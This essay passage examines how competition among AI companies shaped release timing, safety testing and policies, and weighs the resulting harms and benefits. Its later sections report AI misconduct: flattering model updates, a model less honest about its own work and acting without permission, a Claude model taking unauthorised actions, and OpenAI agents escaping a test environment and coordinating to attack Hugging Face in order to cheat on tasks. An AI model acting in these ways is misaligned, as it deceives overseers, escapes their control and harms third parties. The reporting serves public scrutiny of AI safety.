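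The obvious explanation for Google's change of mind is fear of losing the search market, but Google also learned something from ChatGPT. Its managers had worried that a chatbot's errors would damage the company's reputation, and they could now see a hundred million people using one that often made errors. That evidence alone might have led a cautious company to revise its plans. It doesn't explain the faster reviews as well, because the public's tolerance of mistakes is no reason to spend less time looking for them.

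Microsoft was open about its competitive motive. At the launch of the new Bing on 7 February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "the race starts today", and he told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. However, an executive launching a product has reason to make the contest sound dramatic. Microsoft also began with a waiting list. Ten days after the launch, after long conversations had produced some alarming replies, it limited each conversation to five questions.

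Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tried an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and then confirmed it. The confirmation makes this one of the best-supported cases of a company skipping a check, but it does not establish that Microsoft did so because of competition from Google.

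### Testing times

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, by its own account, spent the next six months testing it and making it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. This work continued while ChatGPT was drawing the industry into a race, which is strong evidence that competition did not always cut testing short. But users of the new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, had the model five weeks before OpenAI officially released it.

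OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported, citing anonymous employees, that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that they took a week, and said this was long enough to complete them but not the best way to work. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The short timetable is therefore well established, and it is reasonable to infer from the dates that Google's conference caused it.

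In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who said it had become less thorough. They said staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to examine a model, compared with months in the past, and blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* refers to the same reports of much shorter reviews since GPT-4.

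OpenAI explained the shorter tests differently. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days later, it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence", and experts still carried out deeper investigations. A computer can run thousands of questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 might cover more than a month did in 2022. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor also needs less testing than the first of a new generation.

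Automation only partly answers the complaint. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Automated tests measure what their designers thought of in advance, and those testers needed time to think of other things to check. OpenAI has not published how many hours of expert testing each model received, so outsiders can tell that the testing period got shorter but not how much scrutiny was lost. Faster releases are also partly a commercial choice, because a company that can improve a model every month can still release it less often.

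### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some evidence of competition's effect comes from companies' written policies rather than anonymous accounts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that could cause severe harm. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Since April 2025, *Preparedness Framework v2* has allowed OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases such a model without comparable protection.

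OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause still drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported.

A sensible argument for the clause is that withholding dangerous help from one company's customers protects few people if anyone can already get the same help from another company's model. But each company measures its own contribution against a risk that others have already raised. Suppose one careless release creates 20 units of risk, and five more companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 1 unit. Each can call its contribution small, but together the five have increased the risk by a quarter.

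Under a less noticed passage in the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, when it decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. OpenAI attached none of the clause's three conditions to this. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. There is no sign that either provision weakened the safeguards on Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI's long accounts of those safeguards in August and September 2026 do not cite competitors as a justification.

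Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the new version as the most significant update so far. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

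Anthropic named competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. These on-the-record admissions go against the company's interest, which makes them stronger evidence than a leak about a launch party.

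Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons, writing that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not enough to prove them dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Some safeguards it would eventually need may also be beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite adds that they had pushed for it for about a year, partly because some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

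The argument from competition is that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic withdrew its promise because of what rivals might do, much as OpenAI launched ChatGPT because of what Anthropic might do.

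An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors once models become powerful enough to transform research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
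| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard at reasonable cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | None |

The policy does not list the last situation, although it is the main concern in theories of racing. It is also quite likely, since the leading companies are so close together and Anthropic can claim a lead only with clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause even where the appendix does not require it. The current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its managers.

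Anthropic had relaxed individual rules before. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that constant testing left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, when it first had to apply its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Its technical reasons for both changes may be good, but outsiders still have reason to be wary when a company rewrites a requirement just as it takes effect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He thinks it is oversimplified, but not wrong, to say that competition made the company retreat.

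### Models that companies held back

Anthropic made its most important decision against haste before ChatGPT came out. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic thereby gave up a chance to have the first famous chatbot. This account flatters the company, but the dates support it, as does the fact that the rumour about its launch did not come true.

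Claude's eventual release, however, is evidence that competition ended Anthropic's restraint without anyone at the company having to abandon a principle. Anthropic said it had begun to deploy the model because the gap between Claude and what was publicly available had narrowed. Once OpenAI had released a capable chatbot, keeping Claude private no longer held back the technology.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, for a reason that had little to do with rivals. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman explaining that, once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released them less than a month later. As Gans's model would predict, a company has more to gain from finding mistakes before launch when it cannot correct them afterwards.

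The pauses of 2026 were more serious. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and later reported that the run had restarted on 28 August.

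Anthropic appeared less cautious at first. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to two incidents, in one of which a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The engineers could return only once their new teams had met set standards, and product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

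These measures had drawbacks for the companies, but they were short. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, as it explained the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model four weeks later, on 3 September. Both caution and rivalry shaped the launch. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered Astra to businesses first, so that they could repair their software, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best models.

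OpenAI also missed its own deadline for updating its safety rules. In the 2025 version of its framework, it expected to update them again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting them on 18 August, when Astra was already close to that level or past it.

The extra weeks seem to have helped. OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave a model very hard or impossible tasks and let it cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The pause cannot explain all of the improvement, because Astra was also trained differently, and the improvement did not last.

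On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the new model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks, but was less honest about what it had and had not done and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave these two faults as the reasons in an interview, and told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

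This is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned launch. OpenAI withheld a more capable product, which was nearly ready, because of its own tests, even though it faced a close rival and had a stock-market listing in view. It lost less than it might have, since Astra was already on sale and the company expected to have still better models soon. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it odd that the decision was debated at all, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

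Some restricted launches are weaker evidence of the companies' own caution. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the White House had asked OpenAI for the restricted launch of June 2026, in which customers needed government clearance. OpenAI wanted a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Anthropic, by contrast, acted voluntarily in November when it decided to pause general releases and delay a training run by six weeks. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

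### How far rivalry moved the dates

Leaks and memoirs give a distorted sample of launches. People who lost an argument or left a company in anger are more likely to call a journalist than people who thought the testing went well, and a launch that nobody objected to leaves almost no record. Reporters can also get things wrong. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, updated the story to say that this was disputed.

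Company statements are distorted in the opposite direction. A firm that postpones a model for safety reasons can expect praise and will usually announce it, and it may also describe an ordinary technical delay as caution. But no firm announces that it tested a model for less time than it wanted to. The most reliable evidence is therefore the statements that each side had reason not to make. These include Microsoft's confirmation of the trial in India, the tester's admission about GPT-4o and Kaplan's about Anthropic's policy. On the other side, OpenAI admitted while courting investors that its delays were expensive.

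On that evidence, competition did bring launches forward. The best-documented effects are on Google in early 2023 and on the time OpenAI allowed for testing in 2024 and 2025. Competition probably brought ChatGPT's launch forward by a few months. The effect on Google's chatbot could be larger, because managers had refused to release one for years and might have kept refusing. None of the cases suggests that competition brought a launch forward by many years. Even a few months can matter a great deal if testers would have found a serious fault in that time.

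There is much less evidence about the role of investors. Nearly every account of a hurried launch mentions rivals, but shareholders are mostly in the background, as when Google's share price fell after Bard's mistake. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep producing better models to justify valuations in the trillions. That plausibly explains why they compete so hard, but it makes the restraint shown in 2026 more surprising, because both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time.

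The two-firm example suggests an explanation, because both firms in it would wait if a faulty launch did them enough harm, however strong their rivalry. In 2022 a chatbot's invented facts did OpenAI very little harm. By the summer of 2026 its agents had broken into another company's systems, and a similar failure by a product could have led to lawsuits, government restrictions and the loss of business customers. On this reading, competition sets the pace of launches only while companies suffer little harm from their own mistakes.

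## What early release cost and what it taught

ChatGPT's early mistakes did little damage to OpenAI, but they harmed users and bystanders. Whether haste did more harm than good depends on what would have happened if the launch had come a year or two later, after more testing of much the same technology. Some harms would have happened anyway, because developers knew about the faults that caused them but couldn't fix them. Better tests would have prevented others. The hardest harms to judge are those so rare or gradual that a small trial could have missed them.

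### Counting incidents

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the most widely quoted measure of harm. Its *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, which records cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

The number of incidents in 2025 was 55 per cent higher than the year before, but ChatGPT's weekly users grew faster, from about 300 million in December 2024 to more than 800 million the following October. If every incident had involved ChatGPT, the number per user would have fallen by about 40 per cent, but many involved other technology. In one case, criminals used AI-generated video to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong and trick his fans into sending money.

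The number of incidents recorded also depends heavily on who collects them. Human editors review each submission to the database, which favours English-language news and prominent cases. They also add incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to search news in many languages, and it found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. In a business survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Reported harm has clearly increased, but these totals cannot show how much of it a slower launch would have prevented.

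### Faults that developers already knew about

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Lawyers kept filing invented precedents long after the first fine for doing so in 2023. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected more than 500 court cases involving AI fabrications by the end of 2025.

More years in the laboratory would have reduced models' tendency to give false information, but not eliminated it. One test in Stanford HAI's report uses 6,000 factual questions to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. Across 26 models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, the rate ranged from 22 to 94 per cent. Models do much better when they are given the facts. In a separate test of summarising news articles, 15 leading models introduced false information between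 1.8 and 5.4 per cent of the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination partly on how developers score their models. Suppose a model has a one-in-four chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, guessing earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing loses half a point on average, so the model scores better by saying it doesn't know. Developers could have changed their scoring without delaying releases, although a company that did so alone might have looked worse on the tests its rivals advertised.

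The use of unlicensed books is an even weaker argument for a later launch, because the copying happened during development. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, before it had a product. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

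Haste played a part in the copying. Alsup's ruling quotes Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books instead. At an assumed $10 each, seven million second-hand books would have cost $70 million, about a twentieth of the settlement. But Anthropic's first large funding round, in May 2021, had raised only $124 million. A patient company could have built its library legally, but releasing the finished chatbot later would not have helped the authors.

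### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in a way that made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how an update made its model flatter users. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update because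 the other results were favourable.

OpenAI could have discovered the fault without hundreds of millions of users, but more time would not have helped if it had kept repeating the same tests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already reported flattery in five leading chatbots and shown that human ratings can reward it. OpenAI could have adapted the paper's tests eighteen months before the update. It has since added checks for flattery and said that it will hold back a launch over behavioural problems, even when its metrics look good.

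xAI made a similar mistake with its chatbot, Grok, in July 2025. After an update relaxed its safety filters, Grok produced antisemitic abuse and praised Hitler. xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok's written replies. Users were sharing examples within hours, so a short private trial would probably have revealed the problem.

Outsiders still have little basis for judging whether companies have learned from such failures. Stanford HAI looked at which results seven developers had published for their leading models on nine shared tests of safety and responsibility. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results for more than two tests. Companies also run private tests, but they seldom report the results in a form that allows comparison.

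### Users in distress

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, brought the first wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, GPT-4o had made him psychologically dependent over months of conversation, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him instructions. OpenAI has replied in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

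By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, faced at least ten known lawsuits. The suits concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide, according to an interview in Psychiatric Times (2026). A year later, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

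State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more in October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it for longer. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The eight complaints came from the same lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), share large identical passages, so they are not the result of eight independent investigations.

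Lawsuits can show what may have gone wrong in particular cases, but not how common such problems are. The best available figures come from OpenAI itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The table converts those percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. It also gives the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in deliberately difficult tests, before and after an update to GPT-5 that autumn.

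| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Acceptable replies before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis, and some turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The categories overlap, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more real cases.

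OpenAI needed many users to see this harm clearly, but far fewer than 800 million. A one-week trial with 1,000 people would have had roughly an even chance of showing no sign of psychosis or mania. With 100,000 people, OpenAI could have expected about 70 cases, but it would have needed a comparison group to find out whether the chatbot was causing them. Detecting an increase from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent would take about 150,000 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards. That is a big trial, but GitHub's preview of Copilot had more than a million users.

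Researchers had also warned of the danger early on. Stanford HAI's *LLMs Aren’t Ready for Prime Time. Fixing Them Will Be Hard* describes a 2023 article in which Dora Demszky, Diyi Yang, David Yeager and other researchers wanted developers to measure a model's effect on people as well as asking experts to rate its answers. Yeager's team had asked a model for a speech to calm pupils who were anxious about mathematics. The speech sounded like something a teacher would say, but it did not reduce their anxiety. After further training on speeches by expert teachers, the model's speeches achieved about 80 per cent of the benefit of the experts' own. Yeager imagined AI companies becoming liable for psychological harm "because nobody evaluated these systems' impact on human thinking or behavior".

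OpenAI eventually studied ChatGPT's emotional effects on users. In 2025, it ran a four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and dependence. The researchers did not control how long each person spent, so the result may only mean that lonely people use chatbots more. The trial was also far too small to detect rare emergencies.

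OpenAI did not add emotional dependence and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models until October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. The August version of GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent on the psychosis and mania test, and its replacement scored 92 per cent about two months later. OpenAI wrote the standards itself, but outside clinicians also found that the replacement gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o. This rapid progress suggests that OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem before launch if it had looked for it.

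Public use helped OpenAI find what to fix. Its safeguards had worked less well in long conversations, and it built new tests from realistic examples of such conversations. But it learned this from people who had not volunteered for an experiment, many of whom were very vulnerable at the time. OpenAI still regards spotting a risk that emerges gradually as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

Emotional attachment also makes a product harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. In Gans's terms, people's reliance on the model was harder to reverse than the flattering update had been.

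### Schools

Pupils can finish an exercise with a chatbot's help without learning anything from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems than those without one. In a subsequent exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had access. Another version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, improved practice even more and largely removed the harm in the exam.

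That experiment took place in autumn 2023, about a year after pupils could first use ChatGPT at home. A company could have run it before launch and learned that schools needed a different design built on the same model.

Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 give conflicting results:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That would move a middling pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest pupils gained most.
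- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains from Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor. They were similar to the gains from the lessons without one, and pupils seldom used the tutor.
- At an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, comparing sections of the same course. A middling student would fall to about the 36th percentile.

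Google was testing its own product, but the Sierra Leone result is large. The teachers' involvement may explain much of it. The trials covered different ages, subjects and ways of using the tutor, so averaging them would make little sense. But they suggest that how a school uses a capable model can determine whether pupils learn more or less.

Trials like these would still miss some effects on education. A teacher can keep setting essays if one pupil has a chatbot write theirs, but has to change the homework, and perhaps the exam, if most of the class does it. No company could have observed that adjustment in a laboratory, but it could have given teachers a term's notice.

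### A failure inside the laboratory

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They were apparently trying to do better on the test.

Investigators first thought that one or two OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's independent review found that about 700 had taken part and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets but did not affect its other public models, datasets or applications.

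Keeping a model in the laboratory longer is a precaution only if the laboratory can contain it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment. Researchers who investigated the attack doubt that tighter security alone would be enough as agents become more capable.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI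 spokesperson told Boone that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each incident, the penalties would total at most $400,000. It could instead count each misled customer as a violation, which might make the total enormous. The state also wants the court to order changes and make the defendants give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could do far more to change OpenAI's incentives. None of the state's allegations has been tested at trial.

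### What users and workers gained

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so sales figures miss much of the benefit. Economists try to measure consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) asked Americans how much money they would want in exchange for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million adult users gives roughly $97 billion for 2024. AI companies' revenue from American users that year was about $7 billion.

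The estimate is good evidence that people value these tools, but the method would count emotional dependence on a chatbot as a benefit, because a dependent user would demand more money to give it up. People may also want a product mainly because everybody else has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month on their own, yet would pay $28 for everybody at their university to leave together. A student whose classmates all use ChatGPT could feel the same way about it.

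Trials at work measure performance more directly. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most, while the best gained little speed and lost a little quality. The company began using the tool in 2020, and workers could ignore its suggestions. Language models could therefore produce real gains in limited use well before ChatGPT.

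Evidence on whether AI speeds up programming has changed as the technology has improved. In early 2025 METR studied 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group were about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no improvement. METR suspected the true gain was larger, because many programmers had withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the follow-up.

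The 2025 trial supports one of the critics' points, because customers were paying for a tool that slowed some of them down without their noticing. The follow-up supports the defenders' reply that early products can improve quickly, but it does not show that selling the early versions caused the improvement. Research funded in other ways would also have produced better models.

There is even some evidence of benefits in mental health, where the alleged harms are worst. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults. Symptoms fell by about half on average among users with depression, much more than among people on a waiting list. But the researchers, at Dartmouth College, had worked on Therabot since 2019, trained it on dialogues written by experts, and had staff ready to step in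 during the trial. Their result is weak evidence that a general chatbot is safe when people use it for the same purpose without supervision.

### Putting harms and benefits on one scale

If the release and adoption of large language models had happened three months later, American users would have lost about $24 billion in benefits by the end of 2024, a quarter of that year's estimated surplus. When the US Department of Transportation assesses safety rules, it values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the delay would have been worthwhile only if it prevented harm equivalent to about 1,800 deaths.

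This evidence is too incomplete to settle the question. Nobody knows how many deaths chatbots have caused, or how many they have prevented by persuading somebody to seek help. The surplus covers only Americans and partly measures habit. It also leaves out pupils who learned less, authors whose books companies took, and bystanders such as Hugging Face. Deciding whether small gains for many people can make up for a few families losing a child also requires a moral judgement that even perfect data would not supply.

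The comparison is much easier for an update to an existing product. Delaying ChatGPT's launch would have denied people the whole product for a time, but delaying the flattering version of GPT-4o by a month would only have kept them on the previous version, which OpenAI went back to anyway. They would have lost almost nothing, and OpenAI could have used the month to test for a fault that researchers had already described.

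## The hype cycle and whether the spending can last

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that generative AI was worth about fourteen times as much to Americans in 2024 as AI companies earned from them. Users keep that benefit only while investors cover the gap between the companies' spending and revenue, and investors may stop if the gap grows too large.

People who expect this to happen often describe AI as passing through a hype cycle, in which expectations surge, collapse and then settle at a realistic level. The idea comes from Gartner, a company that sells technology advice to businesses. One of its analysts, Jackie Fenn, drew the first chart of the cycle in 1995.

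### Where Gartner put generative AI

Gartner divides the hype cycle into five phases. In the first, the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, use grows while there is still more hype than proof. In the Trough of Disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, people gradually work out what the technology is good for, and on the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream use takes off.

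| Year | Gartner chart | Position of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Emerging technologies | Listed |
| 2022 | Emerging technologies | Not listed |
| 2023 | Emerging technologies | At the peak |
| 2024 | Emerging technologies | Just past the peak |
| 2025 | Artificial intelligence | In the trough |
| 2025 | Emerging technologies | Not listed |
| 2026 | Generative AI | Split into 30 technologies, none yet on the plateau |

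*AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (BigDATAwire, 2025) notes that Gartner dropped generative AI from its main chart a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In 2024, a Gartner analyst said that businesses were losing their excitement about the models themselves and looking for uses that would earn a return (BigDATAwire, 2024). The following year, BigDATAwire (2025) attributed generative AI's fall into the "trough of disillusionment" to problems inside customers' organisations. Only 43 per cent of these organisations thought their data was ready for AI, and fewer than half had formal policies on who could use it.

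ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled during the year of the trough. The hype cycle chart tracks what businesses expect from a technology, and those expectations can fall while more people use it.

By 2026, generative AI technologies were at different stages of the hype cycle. The Digital Today reporter Hwang writes that applications such as coding assistants and summarising tools were climbing the slope of enlightenment, and that more than half of their target markets had adopted them. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) calls large language models the most mature technology on the chart and predicts that chat assistants will soon reach the plateau of productivity. AI agents, which were close to the peak of inflated expectations in 2025, now have their own chart.

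### Do technologies follow the curve?

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles, and their results did not match the company's reports. They suggested that researchers could still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within older models of how technologies develop.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, found none and did one himself. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) carries the opening of his review. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". The 1995 chart treated speech recognition as almost finished, but it took decades more to mature. Mullany thought only a handful of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared since then had moved through the phases roughly as expected.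 Many appeared only once, and Gartner missed several important ones until they were already in wide use.

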